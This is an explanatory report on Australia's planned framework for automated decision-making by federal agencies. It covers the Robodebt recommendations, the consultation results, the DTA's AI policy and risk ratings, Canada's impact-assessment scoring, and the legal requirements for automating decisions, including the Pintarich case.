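# Australia's planned framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

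## What the government ordered in July 2026

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make a decision, or a material part of one. Australian federal agencies have used it for more than twenty years. Computers calculate welfare payment rates and check travellers at airport SmartGates, and Acts of Parliament authorise automated decisions in migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Some of these systems use artificial intelligence (AI), but most are fairly simple software that applies fixed rules.

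On 20 July 2026 the Australian Government promised a framework to "better regulate" how federal agencies use automated decision-making (ADM). This was one of five priorities in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint media release from six ministers and assistant ministers. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, is responsible for developing the framework, which is intended to make government decisions fair, accurate and transparent, including where agencies adopt new technologies such as AI. The other priorities are a digital duty of care for AI companies, a second round of privacy reform, AI safety in the workplace, and possible changes to consumer law to address surveillance pricing and AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf.

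The ADM item is a single sentence of 39 words. It contains no rules, so agencies running automated systems had the same legal obligations on 21 July as on 19 July. It sets no deadline or budget, and it names no body to enforce whatever the Attorney-General produces. It also leaves open whether there will be a statute, since the ministers promised to "legislate" the duty of care but used the verb "develop" for ADM.

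Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, told ABC Radio the same day that Rowland would work across government on transparency and on a clear code of practice for the whole public service, according to Ikonomou's report for the news agency AAP, *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. He also said there should be "always a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making".

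Ayres did not say whether the code of practice would be binding or advisory. His phrase about a person in the chain could also describe a process in which the computer in effect decides. *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a 2024 consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, lists several ways for an official and a computer to share a decision. In one of them, the computer recommends an outcome and the official signs it off with "no analysis of their own".

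The Australian Government (2026) had been more definite in its March reply to a Senate committee on AI, which stated that the Attorney-General's Department was developing "a consistent legislative framework" for ADM in government services, with safeguards and transparency requirements. The July item omits the word "legislative". The government may have retreated from legislation, or the press release may just have been shortened. The two statements are compatible, because a code of practice could sit under a statute, but nobody outside government can tell from them which instrument to expect.

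The March reply also gives an assurance, missing from the July release, that the framework will be "technology-neutral". A framework limited to AI would miss most of what federal agencies automate. The ministers announced the framework as an AI safety measure, but the failures that made ADM a political problem in Australia did not depend on AI. The home-care assessment tool that drew hundreds of requests for review in 2026 also runs on fixed rules.

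### One decision, and the law around it

A simple example from the consultation paper can be used to explain most of the legal terms. In it, an Act requires an agency to approve a payment if the applicant is over 18. A woman applies and uploads her passport.

Approving or refusing her claim is an *administrative decision*, meaning a decision an official or agency makes under a law. Australian courts have mostly used "decision" to mean something "final or operative and determinative", a test from the High Court's 1990 ruling in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*. An intermediate conclusion does not usually count. If software copies the birth date from the passport and an officer then decides the claim, the copying is only a step towards the decision. The Attorney-General's Department conceded that some automated steps influence the outcome so heavily that they may deserve the same safeguards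 as the decision itself.

A *rules-based system* would handle the claim by following instructions that people wrote in advance, in the form "if this, then that". It would read the date of birth, work out the age, and approve the payment if the age is over 18. It does not learn from data. AI is used where people cannot write such a precise instruction. To check that the applicant is the person in the passport photograph, the agency might use machine learning, in which a program infers patterns from many earlier examples and applies them to a new one. The result is a probability, and sometimes even the programmers cannot explain why the program reached it in a particular case. The department gives the example of a payment that depends on whether a purpose is "charitable", which a program would infer from past applications and rulings.

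These two kinds of system tend to go wrong differently. If a programmer stores ages in whole years and writes the rule as "age greater than 18", the software will refuse every applicant who is 18 and a few months, although each of them is over 18. A careful reader could find that mistake by comparing the code with the Act. A learned system may make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others because of its training data, and nobody could find this by reading the code. Checking the first kind mostly means reading the code and running test cases, while checking the second requires statistics.

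Automation does not have to cover the whole decision. A chapter of the Senate committee's report, the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, sets out five degrees of it. Applied to the passport case, the computer could:

- decide the claim outright
- make an interim assessment that leads up to the decision
- recommend a result to an officer
- guide the officer through the relevant facts, law and policy
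- automate part of the fact-finding, such as extracting the date of birth.

*Discretion* is the freedom the law gives a decision-maker to weigh the facts of a case and choose between outcomes. The over-18 rule allows none. If Parliament added that the agency *may* pay a younger person in special circumstances, an officer would have to consider the individual applicant, including, for example, whether she has left home and why. Software can apply a list of circumstances drawn up beforehand, but the Act would require a judgement about her. The department counted the loss of such individual judgement among the main risks of ADM, alongside biased data, coding errors and the loss of skill among officials who come to defer to the software.

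An applicant who thinks the refusal is wrong has two main routes outside the agency. In *merits review*, a reviewer considers the case afresh and decides what the correct or preferable decision is. The Administrative Review Tribunal mainly does this at federal level. It opened on 14 October 2024, according to the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. The tribunal could look at the passport, see that she is 18 and a half, and grant the payment. In *judicial review*, a court checks only whether the decision was lawful. It would find that the agency had applied a different test from the one in the Act, set the refusal aside, and normally send the claim back to the agency for a new decision.

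Both routes begin only when someone complains. People who trust the computer, or cannot face a tribunal, use neither. A faulty rule can refuse thousands of others, and the agency may settle the few disputed cases one at a time without changing the code. The consultation paper makes this point about Robodebt, which caused considerable harm before review could stop it. This is the main argument for requiring agencies to carry out checks before and during automation, whether or not anybody objects.

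### From Robodebt to the July release

Robodebt, a federal scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts from averaged yearly income, was unlawful and ended only in mid-2020. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated it and delivered its findings on 7 July 2023. The framework originated in two recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023).

Recommendation 17.1 was that the Commonwealth "should consider legislative reform" to introduce a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Consistency was the point because Parliament had been adding ADM provisions to one Act after another since 2001, some with safeguards and some with little more than a bare permission. Holmes attached three conditions to any use of ADM:

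- people affected by a decision should have a clear path to seek review
- departmental websites should disclose that ADM is in use and explain in plain language how it works
- agencies should make business rules and algorithms available, so that independent experts can scrutinise them.

Under Recommendation 17.2, the Commonwealth should consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, "with the power to monitor and audit" automated processes. The audits would cover technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability for clients.

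The government replied in November 2023, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). It answered each of the two recommendations with "The Government accepts this recommendation." This was the stronger of its two forms of acceptance; it used "accepts in principle" when it preferred another way to the same end or wanted to think further. But Holmes had asked the government only to *consider* a legal framework and a monitoring body, so full acceptance committed it only to considering them. The government wrote that it "will consider opportunities for legislative reform" and "will consider establishing a body".

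An earlier page of the same document goes further, stating that the government "has committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework". In the Australian Government's *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, ministers announced new funding for the Attorney-General's Department to develop the framework. No passage commits as strongly to the monitoring body. The government's reply also weakened one of Holmes's three conditions. It undertook to consider transparency that would "enable independent scrutiny", but did not repeat her point that agencies should release business rules and algorithms.

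A year later the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both recommendations as "Ongoing". That same month, on 13 November, the Attorney-General's Department opened a public consultation that ran until 15 January 2025. In its consultation paper, the department asked for views on transparency and on safeguards at three points: before an agency switches a system on, while the system runs, and in each individual decision. It also suggested exemptions, for instance where disclosure would harm national security or reveal trade secrets. The department left the monitoring body for later, saying that work on the framework would first inform the government's thinking about recommendation 17.2.

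In August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department published the results of its consultation in a three-page summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. The department had received 41 submissions and 20 survey responses, and had held eight roundtables and three bilateral discussions. According to its consultation page, also titled *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), it spoke with 46 stakeholders, including disability, social security and migration groups, legal aid commissions, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal services, business and employee organisations, government bodies and academics.

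The main themes in the submissions and meetings were transparency, fairness and accountability, and consistency across government. Participants wanted agencies to tell people when and how extensively they use automated decision-making, and to give explanations a person can understand. They also asked for risk assessments before a system starts, monitoring and audits afterwards, clear points at which a human can step in and replace a wrong decision, and information on how to seek review. They accepted exemptions from the safeguards only in exceptional circumstances, such as national security, law enforcement or protecting someone from harm. The department did not report how many submissions supported each point or where respondents disagreed, so its summary is of limited use in making the difficult choices.

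The survey produced firmer-looking numbers from a very small group. With 20 respondents, each person is worth five percentage points.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Being able to ask for review of an ADM decision | 90% very important |
| A human being able to fix an ADM error | 85% very important |
| Being told of ADM use along with the decision | 80% very important |
| Rules for ADM compared with rules for human decisions | 50% stricter, 40% the same, none less strict |
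| Rules for different types of decision | 65% should vary, 25% the same |
| Rules for different agencies | 55% agencies may adapt them, 35% the same |

The 65 per cent figure comes from the department's chart. The plain-text edition, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), gives 35 per cent for the same answer, which is almost certainly an error because the replies would then total only 70 per cent. Six respondents had not known that agencies use ADM. Of the 13 who had, only six described an experience of it, and four of those experiences were negative or very negative.

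These figures do not represent the Australian public, and the department did not claim that they did. Consistency across government was a leading theme of the submissions and Holmes's reason for proposing a common framework, yet 11 of the 20 survey respondents wanted agencies to be free to adapt the rules to their own needs or the public's. The framework will have to resolve this tension. It could do so by setting minimum duties for every agency and stricter ones for decisions that can do more harm. The department has not announced which approach it will take.

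The 2024 consultation paper described ADM reform as a complement to a separate plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI across the economy. The government later dropped that plan, as Henry Fraser of Queensland University of Technology's law school pointed out in the week of the July release. Any binding duties that the guardrails might have placed on agencies will now have to come from the ADM framework or existing law.

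The government's promise to let people ask for explanations has also weakened. In its 2023 response to Robodebt, the government wrote that there "will also be a right" for people to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made. By March 2026, it was "considering this proposal" as part of its work on the automated decision-making framework.

The immediate prompt for the July release was an announcement by the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, the week before. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the Australian Government set up an Office of AI in his department and promised legislated standards, mostly on the power, water and location of large data centres. The document doesn't cover how agencies make decisions, but in it the government promised AI consumer safety priorities "in coming weeks". The automated decision-making framework appeared among those priorities within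 days.

Fraser thought the priorities were mostly old initiatives that the government had delayed for months or years, including the ADM framework. He is right about the dates, since three years passed between Holmes's recommendation and the July release. The release also added no substance to what the government had said in March. A defender could answer that the consultation was real work and that publicly assigning the task to the Attorney-General makes further delay more awkward. That is a fair point about politics, but the release gives agencies nothing to comply with.

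### The position in December 2026

No draft law, timetable or further consultation paper for the framework came to light between the July release and early December 2026. In May, the department had still described the work as "current consideration" in its submission to the *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's Consultation on Part 13* (2026), which dealt with what agencies must publish about themselves. At the end of July, the department's consultation page on automated decision-making had no update later than 22 August 2025.

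Privacy reform, which Rowland also leads, was on the same list of priorities but moved much faster. She released a consultation paper and draft legislation on 31 August, six weeks after the joint release (Australian Government, *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age*, 2026). The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the only ADM bill of general scope in those months, on 7 September, according to the parliamentary tracker OPAX's page on the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

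The existing provisions on automated decision-making stay in force in the meantime, as the Attorney-General's Department confirmed when it opened the consultation. Anyone checking a federal system now must therefore rely on the Act that governs the particular decision, general administrative law, and agencies' existing policies and guides.

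## Deciding which systems to check and how closely

An agency that wants to check its automated systems has to list them first. It then sorts them by how much harm a mistake could do, so that checking a program that totals postage costs doesn't take up time needed for one that sets an older person's care budget. The definition used to compile the list matters because a system that falls outside it won't be checked.

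### Current use of ADM

Australia appears to have no published count of the federal agencies that use ADM. The nearest official figure comes from a desktop review in which the Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of primary legislation with provisions that authorise ADM. This figure is a poor guide to the number of systems running, because an agency may leave such a power unused or automate steps for which it thinks it needs no power. The provisions are more useful as a cross-check, since a reviewer can ask which system, if any, relies on each provision that applies to an agency.

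AI use is better documented, because most agencies have had to publish a statement about it since February 2025. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) examined 110 of these statements, collected in the second half of 2025. Fourteen bodies reported using no AI, five gave statements too vague to classify, and the other 91 used AI. Workplace productivity was by far the most common use, and many departments stated that they did not use AI to make decisions. One exception was IP Australia, which runs a fully automated trade mark checker that the public uses directly.

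These numbers don't measure the use of ADM. A department that uses AI only to draft emails is among the 91, while one that calculates payments with ordinary software may be among the 14. The coverage is also uncertain. Weatherall and colleagues found no statement for 30 bodies that might be bound to publish one, including the National Disability Insurance Agency, which decides on funding for people with disability. The government's list of 92 complying bodies included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014, according to the government directory. The researchers found no website or statement for it.

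### What each definition would leave out

A list could cover only AI, on the grounds that machine-learning systems are harder to check than ordinary code and a short list leaves staff more time for them. But an AI-only list would have missed Robodebt, and it would miss the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), the rules-based system that has set the level of home-care funding for older Australians since November 2025. It would also encourage arguments about what counts as AI, because it would include a machine-learning fraud score but leave out a score that did the same job for the same people using fixed rules, such as adding ten points for an undeclared bank account.

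An agency might instead list only the decisions that a computer makes alone. This rule is simple to apply, and an official is responsible for every decision left off the list. But the agency could easily take a system off the list by having someone click "approve" at the end. Fraud scores and file summaries would never be listed, because an official always acts on them.

Rules that covered every form of assistance with decisions would apply to nearly everything on an official's screen, including the search box, so governments add a qualifier. Australia's AI policy covers AI that will "materially influence" administrative decisions, and Canada's equivalent covers technology that assists or replaces human judgment. Both tests depend on agencies assessing their own systems honestly. The Australian test is harder to apply before launch, when nobody knows how much officials will rely on the output.

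Another question is whether the framework should cover steps that come before a decision. When software selects a welfare recipient for a fraud review, it usually makes no decision in the legal sense, because the selection doesn't finally settle anything. The recipient may still have to find several years of payslips, and she has no refusal to appeal against. The Attorney-General's Department uses the wider term *administrative action* for exercising a power or performing a function, such as investigating a matter or monitoring conduct. Including such actions would extend the framework to most of what government does to individuals. The department objects that this would also cover actions with no direct effect on anyone's rights, at a cost to agencies "without a clear benefit for individuals". Parliament has been inconsistent, with some Acts allowing automation of named decisions only, some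 extending it to anything related to making a decision, and others including administrative actions generally.

Cost is a good reason not to fully test every small program, but a much weaker reason not to list them, since an entry takes a few lines. An agency can list a wide range of systems and then test each in proportion to its risk. This also leaves a record of the systems it chose not to examine further, so an auditor can dispute those choices later.

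### The federal AI policy

The binding federal rules cover only AI and are set out in the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, written by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the government's adviser on digital projects. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the DTA's *Implementation* (2025). It binds "non-corporate" Commonwealth entities, which are broadly the departments and agencies without a separate legal identity. The DTA encourages corporate entities to follow it but does not require them to. The policy excludes the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. For Home Affairs and the Australian Federal Police, it excludes only intelligence work, so it covers visa processing.

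Since its first version in 2024, the policy has required every agency to name an accountable official responsible for carrying it out. Version 2.0 also requires an accountable owner for each AI use within its scope and an internal register of those uses, according to *Strategy and oversight* by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). Agencies must send the register to the DTA every six months, but the policy does not require them to publish it.

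Entries on the register are for uses of AI, so one piece of software may need several. For a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* gives agencies a choice. They can make one entry and treat it according to its riskiest use, or enter each use separately. Under the same document, a use is in scope if any of these applies:

- its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm
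- it will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public may deal with it directly, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
- it is designed to use personal, sensitive or security-classified information
- the DTA has directed that it is an elevated risk.

An in-scope use needs an owner, a register entry and an impact assessment. Early experiments are exempt if they risk no harm, raise no privacy or security problems, and do not commit the agency to anything.

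The criterion on personal information would on its own cover almost any AI that reads a client's file. But the policy uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, under which a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. Software that only follows instructions written in advance would normally fall outside that definition. The government's separate technical standard for AI doesn't fill this gap, because it excludes automated decision-making, according to a summary by the law firm Dundas Lawyers.

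The duties start in stages:

- by 15 June 2026, agencies had to settle a strategic position on adopting AI
- by 15 December 2026, they must have the register and the named owners in place, and must have begun assessing new uses
- by 30 April 2027, they must have sorted their existing uses and applied the policy to them.

In early December 2026, the register was still days away from becoming compulsory. The Department of Social Services, which is responsible for welfare policy, said in a January 2026 statement that its assessment process was "in development" and gave itself until 1 December to finish it. The ANU School of Cybernetics has reproduced the statement.

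Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency must start assessing a use at the design stage and finish before deployment. It may use the DTA's form or an internal process that gives the same or a higher risk rating. The form opens with a threshold test, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) explains. An officer considers eight risks:

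- poorer access to services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping
- harm to people, organisations or the environment
- loss of privacy
- exposure of sensitive or classified data
- security weaknesses in the system itself
- damage to public confidence.

For each of the eight risks, the officer estimates the likelihood and consequence, assuming only standard controls, and uses a matrix to rate the risk low, medium or high. The highest rating becomes the overall rating. If people disagree or are unsure, they must choose the higher rating. If all eight risks are low, the officer may recommend stopping there, but an approving officer must agree. Otherwise the agency must complete the full assessment, narrow the use until the risks are low, or abandon it.

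If a use is rated high, the agency must also have a board or senior executive oversee it, report it to the DTA after deciding to deploy it, and review it at least every 12 months. For a medium rating, the agency only has to consider senior oversight.

The Digital Transformation Agency's earlier guidance, *Risk assessment for use of AI*, uses a matrix of 25 combinations of likelihood and consequence, of which six are rated low, 11 medium and eight high. Even a minor consequence that is "possible" counts as medium, so it should be hard for a system to leave the assessment at the threshold. If an agency's register consists mostly of low-risk entries that affect real clients, a reviewer should ask to see the reasoning behind the ratings.

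The eight risks do not include the risk that decisions will be legally wrong. An officer who feared another Robodebt would have to record that risk under harm or public confidence, although the form asks separately about legal authority. The public confidence scale is partly political, and its worst grade includes a minister saying they have lost trust in the agency. Because the highest of the eight ratings determines the overall rating, expected embarrassment alone could make a system high-risk.

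### The Ombudsman's guide

*Automated Decision Making* (2025), a voluntary "better practice guide" from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, covers the systems that the AI policy leaves out. The Ombudsman is the independent office that investigates complaints about federal agencies. A working group first published the guide in 2007, and the Ombudsman updated it in March 2025 with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department.

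The guide applies to any computer system that "automates part or all of an administrative decision-making process", from a payment formula to machine learning. It expressly includes systems that recommend a decision, summarise material, make a preliminary assessment or match data from other sources. This is close to the widest definition available. The main doubt is whether it covers automated targeting, which it would do only if choosing whom to investigate is part of a process that leads to a decision.

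The Ombudsman's guide gives agencies a principle for deciding how closely to check automated decisions, but leaves them to apply it. A decision that could seriously harm someone needs more scrutiny than a short-lived one that is easy to reverse, and it needs a plan made in advance for correcting errors. The guide also recommends that lawyers, policy staff and people who run the service work alongside the technologists, and that the team start by mapping where the process calls for judgement. This advice is sound, and the DTA's guidance refers agencies that automate decisions to it. But the guide is not binding, and two agencies could apply it to similar systems and reach quite different levels of scrutiny.

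### How Canada scores its systems

Canada has a compulsory, numerical version of this sorting. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government, requires departments to complete a questionnaire for each system and publish the result. This requirement is broader than the Australian policy in that it covers rules-based systems, but narrower in other ways.

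Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that give an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even when the officer makes the final decision. The guide also treats opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, so the directive can cover systems that select people for fraud investigations. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. In Australia, a similar exemption could leave out much of the older software.

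The Secretariat also exempts systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. Its example is a program that limits eligibility to people aged 18 or over, which is almost the same rule as in the passport case. A programmer could make the same whole-years mistake here, and no impact assessment would be required. Robodebt is a harder case because averaging a yearly income looks like a calculation, and officials who believed their formula reflected the law could have exempted the system in good faith. The exemption is safe only after someone has compared the formula with the Act.

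For systems in scope, the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Of those points, 55 are for data, 52 for impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality and audit trails. If a system earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points, the department deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies to the system.

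For example, a system with 90 risk points out of 169, or 53 per cent, is in Level III. If its safeguards earn 62 points or more, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which moves it to Level II. If they earn 61 or fewer, its score stays the same.

The level determines what the department must do. The table lists the main requirements from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024. The Secretariat has since revised the directive, but according to its 2026 page on the tool, the type of peer review and extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

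| Level | Score | Outside review | Who may decide | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | Documentation | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
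| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

For systems at Level II or above, a department could publish the specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Some duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice, testing and monitoring the system, and telling people how to challenge a decision.

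In the 90-point example, good answers about safeguards would remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department itself scores the safeguards it promises.

Canada's method of adding up points also produces different results from Australia's rule that the highest rating prevails. A Canadian system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision would have 60 points from those two areas, or 36 per cent, which would put it in Level II unless it also scored on data or design. Under the Australian method, a single severe risk can make the whole system high-risk, although several moderate risks never add up to a high one. Canadian departments that don't know an answer must select the option with the lowest score, which rewards a team for not finding out. Australia's instruction to choose the higher rating is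 clearly better.

Canadian departments publish their results, so outsiders can at least see the scores. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage a benefits workload shows 30 risk points and Level I, under an earlier version of the tool. At that level, the department did not have to get peer review or notify clients. Australians would have no comparable document, because the DTA's registers are internal.

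### Five systems compared

The table below applies these definitions to five systems. It assumes that the visa check only looks for empty mandatory fields, and that the Medicare program applies a published fee and percentage without anyone handling the claim. The ratings come from applying the DTA's method and its earlier matrix to rough estimates of likelihood and consequence, so an agency with real error figures might reach different ratings.

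| System | AI only (DTA policy) | Computer decides alone | All ADM (Ombudsman's guide) | Canada's directive | Likely DTA rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for incomplete visa forms | No | No | Yes, as part of the process | No, clerical task | Low |
| Medicare rebate calculation | No | Yes | Yes | No, fixed formula | Medium |
| Welfare-fraud score | Only if it uses AI | No | Yes, if it feeds a later decision | Yes | High |
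| Home-care funding level | No, fixed rules | Yes, if the result is final | Yes | Probably | High |
| Language model that summarises a file | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Medium, or high for grave decisions |

The visa check gets a low rating because a wrongly returned form is a minor and fairly unlikely problem that the applicant can fix. But if an incomplete form counts as no application and the applicant misses a deadline, the consequence is at least moderate and the rating rises to medium.

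An error in the Medicare calculation would cost each patient little but could affect a great many. An unlikely error with moderate consequences is rated medium risk. Neither the DTA's policy nor Canada's directive would require an assessment, so ordinary software testing or patients checking their rebates would have to catch a wrong percentage.

The main danger with the fraud score is that it repeatedly singles out particular groups for investigation. The DTA's guidance classes significant discrimination with tangible harm to several communities as a major consequence, and it rates a risk as high when a major consequence is possible. The harm would be similar if the score came from a fixed list of points, but the DTA's policy would not apply to that score.

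Deciding someone's level of home care also rates high, because too little care can do lasting damage to a frail person. Canada's rules would probably cover a program that makes this decision, because classifying someone's needs replaces an assessor's judgment. They might not cover it if legislation set every rule and left nothing to judge. Canada's scoring could also rate the program lower than its consequences suggest, because simple data and a simple algorithm earn few points. Australia's policy does not require anyone to rate the program, although the DTA's own method would probably put it in the top class.

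The file summary is the easiest of the five to overlook. If the model leaves out a doctor's letter, an official could refuse a valid claim, which would be a moderate consequence in many programs and a major one in a protection visa case. The policy clearly covers the model, which processes personal information. But the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix D*, which agencies must use to classify their AI, lists "document summaries" as an example of workplace productivity, a category for uses that do not materially change administrative outcomes. It lists risk scoring and benefit assessment support as examples of decision-making. An agency may choose more than one category, and it should choose both for this system. Agencies report productivity uses most often, so a reviewer should check those entries for summaries of claimants' files.

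## Confirming that the law allows the automation

An automated decision can be unlawful even if a careful official would have decided the same way. A court asks whether the right person made the decision, whether Parliament gave them the power to make it, and whether they considered what the Act required. Suppose an Act lets a departmental Secretary cancel a payment after weighing the recipient's circumstances. If a program cancels the payment without anyone weighing those circumstances, the cancellation can be unlawful even if the Secretary would probably have cancelled it too. Testing the program's error rate would not reveal this problem, so somebody has to check the system against the Act.

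There are five questions to work through:

1. Whom does the Act name as the decision-maker?
2. Does the Act expressly let a computer make this decision?
3. Does the decision involve discretion or evaluation?
4. Do the coded rules match the Act?
5. Who changes the system when the law changes?

### Who decides, and whether a computer may

Acts usually give a power to a senior office-holder, who delegates it because there are too many cases for one person. The Commissioner of Taxation, for example, may remit (waive) interest on unpaid tax. The Commissioner delegated this power to Deputy Commissioners, and authorised officers exercise it in their name. A reviewer should ask for the document that records each delegation or authorisation, because officials can be wrong about their own powers. In the tax case described below, the officer believed he needed a superior's approval to remit more than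 $75,000, but he could have remitted the whole $335,000 himself.

Software holds no office, so an agency needs a legal provision to let a computer make decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, has published two versions of its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* for agencies. In the version dated 7 November 2025, "express legislative authority is required" whenever a system makes an administrative decision. The version dated 5 March 2026 limits this to decisions "under legislation", which seems to leave out programs that have no statute of their own. According to the Attorney-General's Department, agencies need no such authority for internal tasks such as allocating a minister's correspondence.

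A current example is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. As the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains, the Secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) may arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law, and the law treats each of those decisions as the Secretary's own.

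The second step is a legal fiction, since the Secretary has not seen the file. But it gives the recipient a decision by an identifiable office-holder to challenge, and it prevents the agency from replying that nobody made the decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires agencies to nominate a "natural person", by position or title, as ultimately responsible. Its list of usual nominees nevertheless includes an entity with its own legal personality, which is not a natural person.

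The fiction doesn't give the Secretary any power beyond those in the Act. If the Act requires the Secretary to consider hardship and the program has no field for it, the decision has the same defect as one in which the Secretary ignored hardship. For this reason, bills usually require the person who arranges for the system's use to take reasonable steps to ensure that a person could validly have made its decisions, according to the November note.

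Whether a computer may make the decision also depends on the exact wording of the legal authority. Many Acts refer to a "computer program" that makes decisions, but others mention processes "to assist decision making", which does not clearly allow the computer to decide.

### A letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a computer-generated letter that nobody had meant to send in that form. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 interest. His accountant asked the office to remit all the interest. An officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and agreed that Pintarich could have until 30 January 2015 to pay the tax, intending to deal with the interest later.

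Celantano then entered details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, described as "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge. Celantano had not expected that wording and did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016, the office remitted only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already remitted nearly all of it through the letter and could not use the same power twice.

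All three judges thought that the letter naturally meant what Pintarich took it to mean, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still ruled against him. They relied on a statement from *Semunigus*, a 1999 refugee case, that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an overt act that makes it final. The letter was an overt act, but no official had reached a conclusion about the interest. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair and make people doubt official letters, but they thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often".

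Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He thought the letter met both tests. He compared it to a dictated letter that is mistyped and that an official signs without checking. He warned that nobody could safely rely on such letters if agencies could disown them because of what an officer had privately been thinking. He also doubted that the problem would stay rare, since departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions.

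Kerr's test is fairer to people who receive letters, because they can't know what went on in an officer's head. But the majority's ruling doesn't make every automated decision void. Moshinsky and Derrington called the two elements a general statement that might not fit every issue, and the template program was never meant to decide anything about interest. A provision like section 6A supplies the decision-maker that was missing in this case, although it might not have helped Pintarich, because the program that produced his letter only filled in text.

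Without such a provision, an agency might withdraw a favourable outcome on the ground that nobody had decided it. Someone who received an automated refusal might also face the argument that there was no decision to review.

Pintarich's attempt to take the case to the High Court failed, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*. The majority's approach therefore stood, but the case left open whether a computer can exercise a discretion. In March 2025, the Ombudsman's guide still reported no "clear and definitive guidance from the courts" on whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. It advised agencies not to automate a discretion until they had independent external legal advice.

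New Zealand's Court of Appeal has since ruled on a dispute over case management software. The law firm Simpson Grierson concluded from the case, in *Automation under review*, that calling a process "mechanical" will not necessarily put it beyond judicial review. Australian courts don't have to follow the ruling, but an agency would be unwise to rely on the label.

### Decisions that need judgement

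The drafters group discretions with powers that require an official to evaluate something against a standard. Both versions of the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's note give the same six examples, deciding whether:

- to commence an investigation
- to grant someone a licence
- someone is a fit and proper person
- someone has appropriate qualifications
- someone has made reasonable efforts
- a course of action is in the public interest.

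The list is a prompt to read the Act closely. "Appropriate qualifications" could mean any degree on a published list, which a computer can check, or require someone to compare an unfamiliar foreign degree with a local one. The first example is relevant to welfare-fraud scores. An agency that lets a score trigger investigations automatically has automated a choice that the drafters regard as a matter of judgement.

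An agency preparing a bill must first work out whether the automation will need legislative authority. If so, the March note requires the agency to consult the Attorney-General's Department before instructing the drafters. The Senate committees that scrutinise legislation then check whether the computer may make discretionary or evaluative decisions, whether it could apply predetermined criteria inflexibly to cases that need individual treatment, and whether the agency consulted the department.

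Lawyers say that an official who applies a policy inflexibly is *fettering* a discretion. An official who refuses every late application because that is the policy, without considering why each one was late, has not exercised the discretion. People and programs can both do this, but a program will do it every time unless it is designed to pass unusual cases to an official.

As a partial solution, the November note suggested that an agency might need operating procedures listing the circumstances in which the usual decision-maker "would always be satisfied" about something, or would always make a particular decision. A computer could then handle those cases. But a list that officials could not depart from would itself fetter their discretion. The March version omits the suggestion.

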